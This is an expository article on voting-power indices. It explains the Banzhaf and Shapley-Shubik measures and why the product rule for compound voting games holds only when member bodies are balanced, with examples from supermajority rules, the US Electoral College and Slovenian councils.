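# Why power-index decompositions fail under supermajority rules: the US Senate filibuster as an example

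## What is a power index, and when is a voting game balanced?

A power index is a number that measures how much influence a voter has over the result of a vote, based only on the voting rule. Researchers have calculated power indices for the US Electoral College, the Council of the European Union, the International Monetary Fund and many smaller bodies whose voters have unequal weights or roles. Voting weights can be a misleading guide to power. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, describes a council that decides by simple majority and whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two members can pass a proposal together and none can pass it alone, so the member with 15% has as much power as the member with 48%.

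Many voting systems have layers, as when citizens choose delegates who then elect a president, or when two chambers vote separately on the same bill. Researchers often calculate a voter's power in such a system by multiplying the voter's power within their own body by that body's power in the larger system. This method is exact when every body is balanced, meaning that however its voters split into two camps, exactly one camp is large enough to win. Supermajority rules break this condition. In the US Senate, for example, ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of 100 votes, so neither camp is large enough to win if senators split 55 to 45.

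### Simple games

Calculations of voting power start from a *simple game*, a yes-or-no voting rule described by listing which groups of voters can pass a proposal. Shapley (1954), in *Simple Games*, defined these as games in which each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". A coalition here is any group of voters, from nobody to everybody. It is a *winning coalition* if its members' yes votes are enough to pass a proposal, and a losing one otherwise. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid the word "coalition" because in ordinary politics it means an alliance, while here it means only the set of people who happen to vote yes, whether or not they have agreed on anything.

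Three conditions exclude perverse rules: a proposal passes if everyone votes yes, it fails if everyone votes no, and adding a voter never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. The model does not allow abstention.

A quota and a list of weights are enough to describe many simple games. In the notation [q; w₁, …, wₙ], voter i has wᵢ votes, and a proposal passes when the yes votes total at least the quota q. Napel's council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15], but [2; 1, 1, 1] describes the same game because the winning coalitions are the same. Some rules cannot be described this way, and Napel lists the US federal legislative system, with its House, Senate, Vice-President and President, among them.

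### Critical voters and the Banzhaf index

A voter is *critical* if changing their vote would change the outcome, given how the others vote. The *Banzhaf index* of a voter is the probability that they are critical when all the others vote yes or no by independent fair coin flips. With n voters, the other n − 1 can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ equally likely ways, so the index of voter i is

B(i) = (number of losing coalitions without i that win once i joins) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

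In the weighted game [3; 2, 1, 1], voter A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three of the four votes. There are four cases to check for each voter.

| Voter | Others voting yes | Votes without the voter | Votes with the voter | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nobody | 0 | 2 | no |
| A | B | 1 | 3 | yes |
| A | C | 1 | 3 | yes |
| A | B and C | 2 | 4 | yes |
| B | nobody | 0 | 1 | no |
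| B | A | 2 | 3 | yes |
| B | C | 1 | 2 | no |
| B | A and C | 3 | 4 | no |

A is critical in three cases out of four, so its index is 3/4. B and C are in the same position as each other, and each is critical in one case, so each has an index of 1/4. A has twice as many votes as B but three times the power.

Under majority rule with three equal voters, a voter is critical when the other two disagree. That happens in two of the four ways those two can vote, so each voter's index is 1/2. The members of Napel's council also each have an index of 1/2, although their shares are very different.

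A voter's probability of ending up on the winning side is one half plus half their Banzhaf index, so A's probability is 7/8. A voter with no influence still agrees with the outcome half the time, by chance. Luxembourg was such a voter in the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. The six members had weights of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, with a quota of 12, and Luxembourg had the single vote. The other weights were all even, so the other members' votes could never total exactly 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. Felsenthal and Machover give its index as 0, compared with 3/16 for Belgium and 5/16 for France.

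The coin flips represent ignorance of everything except the rule, not a forecast of how anyone will vote. This is why writers in the field call the result *a priori* voting power.

Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement* that researchers arrived at this measure more than once. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, first published it in 1946, at half its present scale. He was thinking about how nations should vote in a world assembly, and hardly anyone noticed his work. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different index in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which many readers took to be the start of the subject. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of Penrose's approach in 1965, when the Supreme Court's "one person, one vote" rulings had raised legal questions about weighted voting.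 The sociologist James Coleman reinvented parts of it in 1971.

### Influence over outcomes and shares of a prize

A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the probability that the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, if voters join the yes side one at a time and all orders are equally likely.

In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], the three voters A, B and C can be ordered in six ways. A is pivotal in the four orders where A comes second or third, and B and C are pivotal in one each, so the Shapley–Shubik indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. These indices always add up to one because every order has exactly one pivotal voter.

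The two indices grew out of different ideas of what a vote is about. Felsenthal and Machover call these I-power, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, and P-power, a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. The Shapley–Shubik index comes from the theory of such prizes. Coleman objected that most votes have no spoils to divide. A legislature passes or rejects a bill, and the consequences fall on everybody, including those who voted no. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention, where the delegations that back the winning candidate can expect favours. Felsenthal and Machover also point out that secret ballots make it difficult to bargain over the prize, because the partners need some way to check that the others voted as they promised.

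The line between the two is less firm than this suggests. In *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, Haimanko (2025) derives the Shapley–Shubik index without assuming that the voters' powers add up to one, the assumption that ties the index most closely to a prize. The derivation uses an averaging property. If no voter has a veto, a voter's Shapley–Shubik index equals the average of their indices in the games that result from making one voter at a time inactive. Haimanko considers this property reasonable for a measure of influence, and the Banzhaf index lacks it. Still, under the coin-flip assumption, the Banzhaf index directly measures how often one vote decides whether a bill passes.

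### The absolute index and the rescaled one

The Banzhaf indices add up to 5/4 in the game [3; 2, 1, 1] and to 3/2 in three-voter majority. Many authors divide each index by the total so that the results sum to one. The name "Banzhaf index" is therefore ambiguous. Felsenthal and Machover use it for the rescaled version and call the absolute one the Penrose measure, while Haimanko uses it for the absolute probability.

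Rescaling preserves comparisons between voters under a single rule, but not comparisons between rules. If three voters must be unanimous, each has an absolute index of 1/4, because a voter is critical only when both others vote yes. Under majority rule, each has an absolute index of 1/2. The rescaled index is 1/3 in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

The rescaled index can even fall when a voter's influence rises. Felsenthal and Machover start with three voters who must all agree and a fourth who has no vote. If the fourth voter then receives a vote and the quota stays at three, the first voter's absolute index rises from 1/4 to 3/8, but the rescaled index falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the fourth voter has gained influence too.

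A bloc's power index need not equal the sum of its members' indices, although rescaling encourages people to treat power as a quantity that voters divide between them. In the 1958 Council, the indices of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125. If the three had bound themselves to vote together, their bloc of ten votes would have had an index of 0.75.

### Compound games

In a *compound game*, separate groups of voters, called *member bodies*, each decide yes or no, and their decisions are the votes in a further rule, called the *top rule*. The idea goes back to Shapley, whose memorandum *Compound Simple Games II* deals with games in which committees, each with its own voting rule, replace the original players. *Fair Stable Sets of Simple Games* (Talamàs, 2017) calls the parts components and a quotient, and *Banzhaf Power in Hierarchical Voting Games* (Randolph, Goktas and Greenwald,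 2024) represents the whole system as a tree with the individual voters as its leaves.

For example, a town council has three votes and needs two to act. The mayor has one vote, the treasurer has one, and a three-member committee decides by majority how to cast the third.

```
Council (2 of 3 votes needed)
├── Mayor
├── Treasurer
└── Committee (2 of 3 votes needed)
    ├── Member 1
    ├── Member 2
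    └── Member 3
```

The mayor is critical when the treasurer and the committee disagree, which happens with probability 1/2. A committee member is critical when the other two members disagree and the mayor and the treasurer also disagree. These two events are independent, so the probability of both is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The mayor therefore has twice the power of a committee member, and in this example multiplying the absolute indices of the two layers gives the committee member's power correctly.

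The rescaled indices do not multiply correctly even here. Each of the three council votes has a rescaled index of 1/3, and so does each member within the committee. Multiplying gives a committee member 1/9 and the mayor 1/3, a ratio of one to three. The absolute indices of the five people add up to 7/4, and dividing by that total gives each member 1/7 and the mayor 2/7, so the true ratio is one to two. The mistake is easy to miss because the wrong figures also sum to one. It arises because rescaling divides each body's indices by that body's own total, which is 3/2 for the committee and 1 for the mayor, who is a body of one, so the divisors do not cancel. Absolute indices multiply correctly because they are probabilities, and the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities.

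Dubey, Einy and Haimanko (2005), in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index*, took multiplication across layers as an axiom, together with two milder conditions, and proved that the Banzhaf index is the only index that satisfies all three. One condition is that no voter has negative power and at least one has positive power. The other is that when a rule gains new winning coalitions, the change in each voter's power depends only on which coalitions are new. The index does not multiply across layers in every compound game, however, and whether it does depends on balance.

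### Proper, strong and balanced games

A coalition's complement is the group of all the other voters. A simple game is *proper* if a coalition and its complement never both win, and *strong* if they never both lose. It is *balanced* if it is both proper and strong, so that a coalition wins exactly when its complement loses.

Three voters, A, B and C, can form eight coalitions, which make four complementary pairs: the empty coalition and ABC, A and BC, B and AC, and C and AB. ABC always wins and the empty coalition always loses, so only the other three pairs can contain two winners or two losers.

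| Rule for three voters | Winning coalitions | What happens in A\|BC, B\|AC and C\|AB | Banzhaf index of each voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | AB, AC, BC, ABC | the pair wins, the single voter loses | 1/2 |
| Unanimity | ABC | both sides lose | 1/4 |
| Any one suffices | all except the empty one | both sides win | 1/4 |

Majority rule is balanced. Unanimity is proper but not strong, because neither A alone nor B and C together can pass a proposal. A rule under which any one yes vote suffices is strong but not proper, because both sides can win. Winning here means being able to pass a proposal, so A could carry one motion, and B and C could carry the opposite motion in another vote. Napel mentions real examples of both kinds of rule. In some parliaments, less than a majority can set up a commission of inquiry, so the government's side and the opposition can each do it. There are also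 two-thirds requirements that neither side can meet.

A simple majority rule does not guarantee balance. In the game [3; 2, 1, 1], a proposal needs more than half of the four votes, so when A opposes B and C, the vote is tied two to two and neither side wins. Randolph and colleagues point out that a majority rule is always balanced if no tie can occur, because exactly one side of every split then has more than half the weight.

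In a balanced game, exactly half of all coalitions win, one from each complementary pair. But a game in which half of all coalitions win need not be balanced. For example, suppose a game has four voters, and the winning coalitions are AB, AC, CD, every group of three and the whole group. Eight of the sixteen coalitions win, yet the game is not proper, because the complements AB and CD both win, and it is not strong, because the complements AD and BC both lose. The extra win in the first pair offsets the missing win in the second, so the total is still half.

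Balanced games have several other names. Randolph and colleagues give "proper strong" as a synonym, and Napel uses "constant sum" and "decisive". Mathematicians also call them "self-dual" because each is its own dual, the game in which a coalition wins exactly when its complement loses in the original. For example, the dual of a game that requires unanimity is the game in which any one voter is enough to win. A few authors write only "strong" when they mean both proper and strong.

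Elsewhere in cooperative game theory, "balanced" has an unrelated meaning. It describes a game with a non-empty *core*, which means the players can divide the winnings so that no coalition could do better by leaving and acting alone. Three-voter majority is a balanced voting rule, but its core is empty. However the three voters divide a prize, at least one pair receives less than all of it, and that pair could win all of it without the third voter. Unanimity is an unbalanced voting rule, but every division of the prize is in its core because no smaller group can win anything.

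## Why can power be multiplied down a hierarchy of balanced bodies?

The *product rule* gives a voter's Banzhaf index in a compound game as the product of two simpler indices:

B(voter in the whole system) = B(voter in their member body) × B(member body in the top rule)

The rule is exact if every member body is balanced and no voter belongs to more than one. It extends to systems with more layers by using one factor for each layer between the voter and the final outcome.

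### Two independent events

Suppose nine voters are divided into three districts of three. Each district decides by majority, and the final result follows the majority of the districts. A voter in the first district can change the result only if the other two voters in the district disagree, so that the voter decides the district's vote, and the other two districts disagree, so that the first district's vote decides the result. Miller calls such a vote "doubly decisive" in *A Priori Voting Power When One Vote Counts in Two Ways*.

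Different people's votes settle the two events, so, as in the town council, they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

The first probability is the voter's Banzhaf index within the district. The second is the district's Banzhaf index in the top rule, provided that the districts' decisions have the same probabilities as independent fair coin flips. Balanced districts meet this condition. A body's *passage probability* is the chance that it decides yes when its members vote by independent fair coin flips. In a balanced body exactly half of all coalitions win, so its passage probability is 1/2. The districts also decide independently, because they have no voters in common.

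In the example both indices are 1/2, so the product is 1/4. Direct counting gives the same answer.

| Other voters | Possible vote combinations | Combinations in which they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two colleagues in the first district | 4 | 2 |
| Six voters in the other two districts | 64 | 32 |
| All eight | 256 | 2 × 32 = 64 |

Each of the two districts votes yes in four of its eight combinations and no in the other four, so they disagree in 4 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 32 cases, the number in the second row. The voter is critical in 64 of 256 combinations, or 1/4.

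Miller lists all 256 combinations and also finds that the voter is critical in 64. In 40 of these, the other eight voters split four to four, so the voter would also be critical in a direct vote among all nine. In the remaining 24, the others split five to three, and the voter can make the side with fewer votes overall win by giving it a second district. In a direct majority vote, the voter would be critical in 70 combinations, slightly more than under the district system.

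### The multilinear extension

A general proof is easier with a polynomial that Owen (1972) introduced. The *multilinear extension* of a simple game gives the chance that a proposal passes when each voter i independently votes yes with probability xᵢ. To construct it, take each winning coalition, write down the probability that exactly its members vote yes, and add up the results:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = sum over winning coalitions S of (product of xᵢ for i in S) × (product of 1 − xᵢ for i not in S)

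For majority rule with voters A, B and C, who vote yes with probabilities a, b and c, the winning coalitions are AB, AC, BC and ABC. The polynomial is

f = ab(1 − c) + ac(1 − b) + bc(1 − a) + abc = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

If every probability is 0 or 1, the votes are certain, so f is 0 for failure and 1 for passage. If every probability is 1/2, f is the probability of passage, here 3/4 − 2/8 = 1/2.

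The function f is linear in each variable, so its partial derivative with respect to xᵢ is the value of f when voter i is certain to vote yes minus its value when voter i is certain to vote no. Adding a yes vote never makes a passing proposal fail, so this difference is the probability that voter i is critical. In the majority example, the derivative with respect to a is b + c − 2bc, the probability that B and C disagree. At b = c = 1/2 it equals 1/2, which is A's Banzhaf index.

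Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that, in general, a voter's Banzhaf index is the partial derivative of the multilinear extension with every variable set to 1/2. The weighted game [3; 2, 1, 1] is another example. Its winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC, so f = a(b + c − bc). At the midpoint, the derivative with respect to a, b + c − bc, is 3/4, and the derivative with respect to b, a(1 − c), is 1/4. These match the indices from the case-by-case count.

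### Proof of the product rule

Take a compound game with m member bodies. Let g₁, …, gₘ be the multilinear extensions of the bodies and h the multilinear extension of the top rule. Body j says yes with probability gⱼ, and the bodies decide independently. The chance that a proposal passes in the whole system is therefore the top rule's polynomial with the bodies' polynomials in place of its variables:

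F = h(g₁, …, gₘ)

Suppose voter i belongs to body b. A change in xᵢ can affect F only through g_b, so the chain rule gives a single product:

∂F/∂xᵢ = ∂h/∂y_b (g₁, …, gₘ) × ∂g_b/∂xᵢ

Here y_b is the variable for body b in the top rule. When every voter's probability is 1/2, the left side becomes the voter's Banzhaf index in the whole system, and the last factor becomes the voter's index within body b. The remaining factor is the derivative of h at the point (p₁, …, pₘ), where pⱼ is the passage probability of body j.

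This is the step that needs balance. If every body is balanced, every pⱼ equals 1/2, and the derivative of h at (1/2, …, 1/2) is the Banzhaf index of body b in the top rule. If the other bodies have passage probabilities other than 1/2, the derivative can differ from that index, and the product rule can fail.

*The Banzhaf Value and General Semivalues for Differentiable Mixed Games* (Haimanko, 2017) gives essentially this proof for a wider class of games, including games with a continuum of individually negligible players. Haimanko's version requires balanced member bodies but puts no condition on the top rule. For example, if all three districts in the earlier example must agree, the top rule is unbalanced and each district's index in it is 1/4. The product, 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, is correct because the voter's two colleagues disagree with probability 1/2 and the other two districts both vote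 yes with probability 1/4.

The voter's own body does not need to be balanced either, because the derivative of h with respect to y_b does not depend on y_b, the passage probability of body b. For a particular voter in a two-layer system, it is enough that all the *other* bodies have passage probabilities of 1/2.

The proof depends on each voter having only two options. *Multilinear extensions and values for multichoice games* (Jones and Wilson, 2010) shows that the product rule does not extend to compound games in which players choose among more than two levels of participation.

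### More layers and less computation

When a balanced top rule combines balanced bodies, the whole system is also balanced. If every voter switches sides, every body reverses its decision, so the final outcome reverses. The system can therefore serve as a member body in a larger one, where the product rule applies again. Randolph and colleagues state the product rule for hierarchies of any depth that are balanced throughout.

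The product rule greatly reduces the computation needed. Calculating one voter's index from the definition means checking up to 2ⁿ coalitions, where n is the number of voters. The product rule takes about 2ᴷ checks at each of d levels, where K is the largest number of members in any one body. For example, a thousand voters could form ten regions, each made up of ten groups of ten. The definition would require around 2¹⁰⁰⁰ checks, a number with 302 digits, while the product rule would need about 3 × 2¹⁰, or roughly 3,000.

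When all n members of a body have equal votes and decide by majority, even these checks are unnecessary. The probability that a member is critical is C(n − 1, k) / 2ⁿ⁻¹, where k is (n − 1)/2 rounded down and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the other members.

Randolph and colleagues use this formula to compare voters in two Slovenian municipalities. Voters elect a local council, the council chooses a national councillor, and the 40 members of the National Council vote on legislation.

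| Probability of being critical | Velenje | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|
| Voter, in electing a local councillor | 0.00796 | 0.00313 |
| Local councillor, in choosing the national councillor | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| National councillor, in the National Council | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Voter, in the National Council (product) | 0.000140 | 0.000047 |

By this calculation, a voter in Velenje has about three times the power of a voter in Ljubljana. The National Council is not strictly balanced, because a 20–20 tie defeats a proposal, but its voting rule is at the top of the hierarchy, so the imbalance does not affect the product.

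The model of the local elections is more doubtful. It treats all 10,039 voters in Velenje as electing one councillor, although the council has 33, and does the same for Ljubljana, which has 65,041 voters and 45 councillors. If each councillor represented a separate ward of equal size, the ratio would be about 2.6 instead of 3. If all voters in a municipality elected the whole council together, the councillors would share the same voters and their votes would not be independent, so the product rule would not apply.

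### The Electoral College

The best-known use of the product rule is the US presidential election. Almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, so the election is a compound game with the states as member bodies. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) first used computer calculations of how often each state's bloc of electoral votes could change the national result. He then worked out how often a resident could change the state's result, and combined the two.

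The second step shows why large states have an advantage. In a majority vote, one voter decides the result in 50% of the combinations of the others' votes when the group has three people, and in 27.3% when it has nine. Tripling the group therefore cuts the voter's chance of deciding the result by a little under half, not by two thirds. In a large group of N voters, the chance is close to √(2/(πN)), so it falls in proportion to the square root of the population.

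In the 1960 census, New York had about 74 times as many people as Alaska. A New Yorker was therefore about one ninth as likely as an Alaskan to decide their state's vote. But New York had 43 electoral votes and Alaska had 3, which more than made up for the difference. Overall, Banzhaf found that a New Yorker had 1.8 times the power of an Alaskan and 3.312 times the power of a resident of the District of Columbia, where voters had the least power.

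Miller repeated the calculation with the apportionment from the 2000 census and found that a voter in California had about 3.5 times the power of a voter in Montana. He also found that a direct national vote would give voters in every state except California more power than they have under the Electoral College.

States with an even number of voters can have ties, so they are not perfectly balanced if a tie counts as a no. The effect is tiny, since the passage probability with a million voters would be about 0.4996. If a coin toss settles ties between the two candidates, the probability is exactly 1/2.

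A more serious problem arises when one vote counts in two bodies. Maine and Nebraska award one electoral vote to the winner of each congressional district and two to the winner of the state. When Banzhaf examined a proposal to use this system nationwide, he calculated a voter's power through the district and through the state separately and added the results. But a vote that helps a candidate win the district also helps the same candidate win the state, so the two bodies' decisions are not independent.

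Miller measured the error in a simplified system with 100,035 voters in 45 equal districts. Each district has one electoral vote, and the winner of the overall popular vote receives six more. Adding the separate products gives each voter an index of 0.00294. This cannot be right, because Felsenthal and Machover proved that no simple game can give voters a higher average index than a direct popular vote, which gives 0.00252. Miller estimated the true value at about 0.00249 from 1.2 million simulated elections. For the nationwide district plan, he found that the sums work fairly well for comparing states, but that each should be reduced by about 20%.

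### The product rule as an axiom

The product rule simplifies calculation and can also justify choosing the Banzhaf index over other indices. According to Haimanko, Owen used it this way in 1978, in one of the first sets of axioms for the index. Owen's main axiom requires a voter's power in a compound game to equal their power in their own body times the body's power in the top rule, but only when the member bodies are balanced. Owen also allowed a coalition within a body to control the body's vote with some probability between 0 and 1. Balance then means that the probabilities for a coalition and its complement add up to 1.

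*Compound voting and the Banzhaf index* gives a similar result using three axioms. The Shapley–Shubik index satisfies two of them, positivity and transfer, but fails the third, multiplication. For example, in the town council with a mayor, a treasurer and a committee of three, each council vote has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3, and so does each member within the committee. The product is 1/9, but a committee member's actual index is 2/15.

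A simple calculation suggests why multiplication leads to the Banzhaf index. Suppose a voter's power were the probability of being critical when each other voter independently votes yes with a fixed probability t. The product rule would then require every balanced body to vote yes with probability t. A three-member body using majority rule votes yes with probability 3t² − 2t³, which equals t only when t is 0, 1/2 or 1. If t is 0 or 1, the other voters are unanimous, so nobody is ever critical under majority rule. This violates positivity, which requires at least one voter to have some power. That leaves t = 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf index. The Shapley–Shubik index instead averages the probability of being critical over all values of t between 0 and 1, weighted equally.

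A weaker axiom, *composition independence*, requires only that a voter's power stay the same when other balanced bodies change their internal rules to different balanced ones. The product rule implies this, since neither of its factors depends on how the other bodies decide. Composition independence also singles out the Banzhaf index, but it requires more support from other axioms. These are positivity, transfer, equal treatment of voters with the same role, a condition that fixes the power of voters who never affect the outcome or who decide it alone, and a mild requirement related to total power.

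The town council shows what the axiom excludes. If one person holds the council's third vote, the mayor has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If a three-member committee holds it instead, the mayor's index falls to 3/10, although the mayor still has one of the council's three votes. The mayor's Banzhaf index is 1/2 in both cases.

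## What goes wrong when winning and losing are not complements?

The product rule is exact when each of the other member bodies is equally likely to vote yes or no. A body that requires unanimity or a supermajority votes yes less than half the time when its members vote by coin flip. This changes how often the other bodies' decisions matter, so the product rule can overstate or understate a voter's power.

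### The corrected formula

The proof of the product rule already contains the correct formula, one step before it brings in balance. If voter i belongs to body b, then

B(i in the whole system) = B(i in body b) × D_b

Here D_b is the probability that body b is critical in the top rule when each other body approves the bill with its own passage probability. In terms of multilinear extensions, D_b is the derivative of h with respect to y_b at the point (p₁, …, pₘ). The product rule uses the derivative at (1/2, …, 1/2) instead.

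The mistake is therefore in the second factor, not in the multiplication. The probabilities of the two events still multiply, because different people's votes decide each one. Correcting the second factor takes only one more number for each body, the share of its coalitions that win.

Reliability engineers use a similar formula for machines built from modules. In *Lecture 8* of a University of Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl define a component's structural importance, a measure they credit to Birnbaum, as the fraction of all states of the other components in which this component decides whether the machine works. This is the Banzhaf index with "works" and "fails" in place of yes and no. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) also defines the Banzhaf index for system components. A component's importance in the machine is its importance within its module times the module's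 importance in the machine. No balance condition is needed if the module's importance is calculated from the actual reliability of the other modules. If a module needs all three of its components and each works half the time, the module works one time in eight. Using 1/2 for that module would cause the same error as the product rule does for a voting body.

### A majority body and a unanimity body

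Suppose six voters form two bodies of three. Body M decides by majority and body U by unanimity. Four of M's eight coalitions win, so its passage probability is 1/2. Only one of U's eight coalitions wins, so its passage probability is 1/8. Each member of M has an index of 1/2 within M, and each member of U has an index of 1/4 within U.

In the first case, a proposal needs the approval of both bodies. A member of M is critical when the other two members of M disagree and all three members of U vote yes. The first condition holds in 2 of 4 cases and the second in 1 of 8, so the member is critical in 2 of the 32 combinations of the other five votes, or 1/16. In the top rule, each body has an index of 1/2 because it is critical when the other approves. The product rule multiplies this by the member's index within M, also 1/2, and gives 1/4, which is four times too high.

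If approval by either body is enough instead, a member of M is critical when the other two members disagree and U rejects. This happens in 2 × 7 = 14 of the 32 combinations, so the member's index is 7/16. The product rule still gives 1/4, because each body's index in this top rule is also 1/2.

| Approval needed | Voter | Correct index | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bodies | Member of M | 1/16 | 1/4 |
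| Both bodies | Member of U | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Either body | Member of M | 7/16 | 1/4 |
| Either body | Member of U | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The product rule gives the same results for both systems because their top rules are duals of each other, and a voter always has the same Banzhaf index in a game and in its dual. But U often refuses, which makes M's decision irrelevant if both bodies must agree and decisive if approval by either is enough.

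The error can also reverse a ranking. When both bodies must agree, a member of M has half the power of a member of U, but the product rule gives the member of M twice as much power as the member of U.

With more bodies, the errors can multiply. Suppose three unanimity bodies of three voters join M, and all four must approve. The correct second factor for a member of M is (1/8)³ = 1/512, while the product rule uses (1/2)³ = 1/8, which is 64 times too large. If approval by any one of the four is enough, the correct factor is (7/8)³, or about 0.67. The product rule again uses 1/8, less than a fifth of the correct value.

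### Which body's imbalance matters?

In the two-body examples, U and both top rules are unbalanced, but the product rule gives wrong figures only for M, the balanced body. The product rule differs from the correct formula only in the passage probabilities it uses for the *other* bodies, so imbalance in a voter's own body or in the top rule does not make that voter's figure wrong.

The product rule is therefore wrong by the same factor for every member of a body. If one member of M had three times the power of another, the product rule would still give the correct ratio. But it can give the wrong ratio between members of different bodies.

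Some top rules tolerate an unbalanced body. Suppose three bodies decide by majority, and the two bodies other than the voter's own have passage probabilities q and r. The voter's body is critical when those two disagree, so

D = q + r − 2qr = 1/2 − (1 − 2q)(1 − 2r)/2

If either q or r is 1/2, the last term is zero and the product rule is exact. One unbalanced body among the three therefore causes no error, but two cause an error for the members of the third. Suppose each of the two unbalanced bodies has three voters. If both require unanimity, D is 7/32 instead of 1/2. If one requires unanimity and the other needs only one yes vote, their passage probabilities are 1/8 and 7/8, so they disagree more than half the time and D rises to 25/32.

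A formula from theoretical computer science explains this pattern. *Fourier growth of structured 𝔽₂-polynomials and applications* (Błasiok, Ivanov and colleagues, 2021) studies functions built from smaller functions that share no variables, as compound games are. If a yes counts as +1 and a no as −1, a body's average decision is 2p − 1, which is zero when half its coalitions win. D_b then equals the body's Banzhaf index in the top rule plus correction terms, each of which has the average of at least one other body as a factor. For a majority of three bodies, the only correction term contains both of the other averages, so it disappears if either is zero. When two bodies must agree, the correction contains only the other body's average, so it disappears only if that average is zero.

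In systems with more layers, the bodies that vote alongside the voter's own body, and alongside each larger body that contains it, matter to the voter. How likely each of them is to vote yes depends on everything beneath it. Suppose a region decides by a majority of its three towns, and each town decides by unanimity among three residents. Each town votes yes with probability 1/8, so the region votes yes with probability 3(1/8)² − 2(1/8)³ = 11/256, or about 0.04. Simple majority is a balanced rule, but here it makes the towns' imbalance worse. Checking the rule at each level separately is therefore not enough if the bodies further down are unbalanced.

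### Balance is sufficient but not necessary

The product rule requires passage probabilities of 1/2, but a body can have a passage probability of 1/2 without being balanced. The four-voter game with the smallest winning coalitions AB, AC and CD is unbalanced, because AB and its complement CD both win. Half of its coalitions still win, because AD and its complement BC both lose.

Suppose this four-voter body replaces U alongside M. If both bodies must approve, a member of M is critical when the other two members of M disagree, which happens in 2 of 4 cases, and the four-voter body approves, which happens in 8 of 16. That is 16 of 64 combinations, or 1/4, matching the product rule. If approval by either body is enough, the four-voter body must reject instead, which also happens in 8 of 16 cases, so the answer is again 1/4.

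In research on Boolean functions, "balanced" often has this weaker meaning. *On the Converse of Talagrand's Influence Inequality* (2015) defines a function as balanced if its output is 0 with probability 1/2. It also defines the *influence* of a variable as the probability that flipping it changes the output, which for a simple game is the Banzhaf index. The product rule requires only this weaker balance. Such balance carries over from one layer to the next, so if half the coalitions win in every body below the top, each of those bodies has a passage probability of 1/2, however many layers there are.

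The product rule can hold for a particular top rule even when a body's passage probability is not 1/2, as the majority of three bodies shows. But for it to hold under every top rule, each body's passage probability must be 1/2. Suppose some body has a passage probability p other than 1/2, and the top rule requires that body and one other to agree. The correct second factor for members of the other body is then p, but the product rule uses 1/2.

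### Supermajority rules

For supermajority rules the two kinds of balance coincide because these rules are proper, meaning that a coalition and its complement never both win. With n voters, the 2ⁿ coalitions form 2ⁿ⁻¹ complementary pairs. Each pair contains at most one winner, so at most half of all coalitions win. Exactly half win only if every pair contains a winner, which means that the game is balanced. Conversely, in every balanced game exactly half of all coalitions win.

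*Generating functions partitioning algorithm for computing power indices in weighted voting games* (2010) gives a simple test: a weighted game is proper if its quota is more than half the total weight. A coalition and its complement cannot both hold more than half. Every supermajority rule passes this test, so no extra wins can make up for the missing ones, as they do in the four-voter game. If d is the share of coalitions that lose and whose complements also lose, the passage probability is

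p = (1 − d)/2

For example, suppose a committee of five needs four votes. Every coalition of two or three members loses, and so does its complement. These make up 20 of the 32 coalitions, so d = 5/8 and p = 3/16. Counting the winning coalitions directly gives the same p, since five have four members and one has all five, for a total of 6 out of 32.

The committee's members can stop proposals much more easily than they can pass them. A coalition is *blocking* if its complement loses, so that nothing can pass without at least one of its members. In a balanced game, the blocking coalitions are exactly the winning ones. In the committee of five, any two members can block, so there are 26 blocking coalitions and only 6 winning ones.

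A rule can look like a supermajority rule and still be balanced. With three equal voters, a 60% threshold requires two votes, the same as simple majority. In general, if a proposal needs k votes from n equal voters and k is more than half of n, the rule is balanced only when k = (n + 1)/2, which requires n to be odd.

Simple majority is also unbalanced in a body with an even number of members if a tie defeats the proposal. With four members, five of the sixteen coalitions win, so the passage probability is 5/16. If this four-member body must agree with another body, the product rule overstates the power of the other body's members by 60%. The error shrinks as the even-numbered body grows.

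An even-sized body can avoid ties without giving anyone extra power, but not by simple majority. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (2026) examines when a rule for two-candidate elections can be fair to the voters and never tie. If fairness means that every voter has the same Banzhaf index, such a rule exists for any number of voters except two, four and eight. A six-member body could therefore have a balanced rule that gives its members equal power.

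### Was the condition already known?

Randolph and colleagues (2024) are not quite right to describe balance as a "previously undocumented" assumption of the product rule, or as "necessary" for it.

Owen's 1978 axiom for the Banzhaf index already required every member body to be decisive, as Haimanko pointed out in 2017, seven years before the claim. The 2019 work that introduced composition independence states the same condition in a footnote and gives simple majority with an odd number of voters as an example.

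Still, readers could easily miss the condition. The abstract of *Compound Voting and the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey, Einy and Haimanko, 2003) describes a voter's value in a compound game as the product of two powers and mentions no restriction. Some restriction is needed because the Banzhaf index itself would otherwise violate the axiom, as the example with M and U shows. Jones and Wilson likewise contrast multichoice games with "the behavior in simple games", as if the product rule held for all simple games.

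Haimanko calls the member bodies the second tier, while the 2003 abstract calls them the first tier. The condition applies to the member bodies, but someone who reads both could mistakenly apply it to the top rule.

A composition theorem needs no balance condition if its second factor uses the bodies' actual passage probabilities, so a theorem that omits the condition may still be correct. Owen announced a composition theorem in 1975, based on the derivative of the multilinear extension at the midpoint, and the abstract doesn't mention a balance condition. His example was the Electoral College, where the condition hardly matters because majority votes in large states are so close to balanced.

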